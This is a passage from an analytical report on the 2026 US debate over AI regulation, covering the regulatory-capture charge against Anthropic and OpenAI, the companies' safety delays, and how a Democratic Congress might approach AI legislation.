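They also disagreed about what to do. Sacks used the charge to argue against new rules. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought Trump was a fool to say no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Wimbish and Dayen suggested that the government use existing laws. The label therefore reduced both sides' trust in the company leaders but did not lead to a shared alternative.

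Amodei had expected the accusation, writing in his September essay that Anthropic had long supported regulation even when this brought charges of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. In November he added that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, because one company that broke ranks could endanger everyone.

His principles apply to frontier models, so most of the custom models that Sacks mentioned would probably be exempt. This weakens the claim that start-ups would suffer, but it leaves the plan open to the objection Newsom raised when he vetoed SB 1047, that small models can be dangerous too. Safety advocates worry particularly about small models that anyone can download and alter.

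The companies could also point to delays they had accepted. Anthropic put off training its next model by six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It also began waiting 14 days after training each model before letting it do research on improving future ones. Altman postponed OpenAI's sale of shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions".

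A warning is more believable when the person giving it sacrifices something, but these sacrifices were modest. OpenAI was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic's 14-day wait is also far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wanted the law to require. Sacks could reasonably ask why the company did not wait longer if the danger was so great. Amodei could answer that he wanted a law because Anthropic would fall behind if it waited alone.

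The rules might be worth having even if the companies' motives were mixed. DuPont accepted limits on CFCs partly because they would bind its competitors, and the ozone layer still benefited. But officials could check the case for a CFC treaty against the EPA's own risk assessment, whereas the companies asking for AI rules hold much of the evidence about the most advanced models. Governments could rely less on the companies' word if outside evaluators had real access.

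### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

Some people saw the midterm results as a message about AI. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that voters had shown they were unhappy about AI, and Sanders said it had become a major campaign issue across the country. It is hard to tell how many votes the issue changed. A few weeks before the election, more Americans trusted neither party on AI than trusted either one.

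From January 2027 Democrats will choose the chairs of congressional committees, who can summon company leaders and demand documents without Trump's consent. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, said AI would be a top priority of the new majority. Passing a law will be harder, because Trump can veto it. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects a veto and thinks it possible but unlikely that enough Republicans would join Democrats to override it. Parthasarathy is more hopeful, because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

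Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that members of both parties have formed an AI caucus. It also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Given these views, legislators may find it easier to support the rules that Amodei and Altman want if they present those rules as restraints on the two men.

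The Democratic victory may also make AI regulation look more like a Democratic cause. Murphy had urged his party to "go on offense" against the industry and its ties to Trump. That approach could help Democrats win elections, but it would make it harder for Republicans to vote for a Democratic bill. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new AI law.
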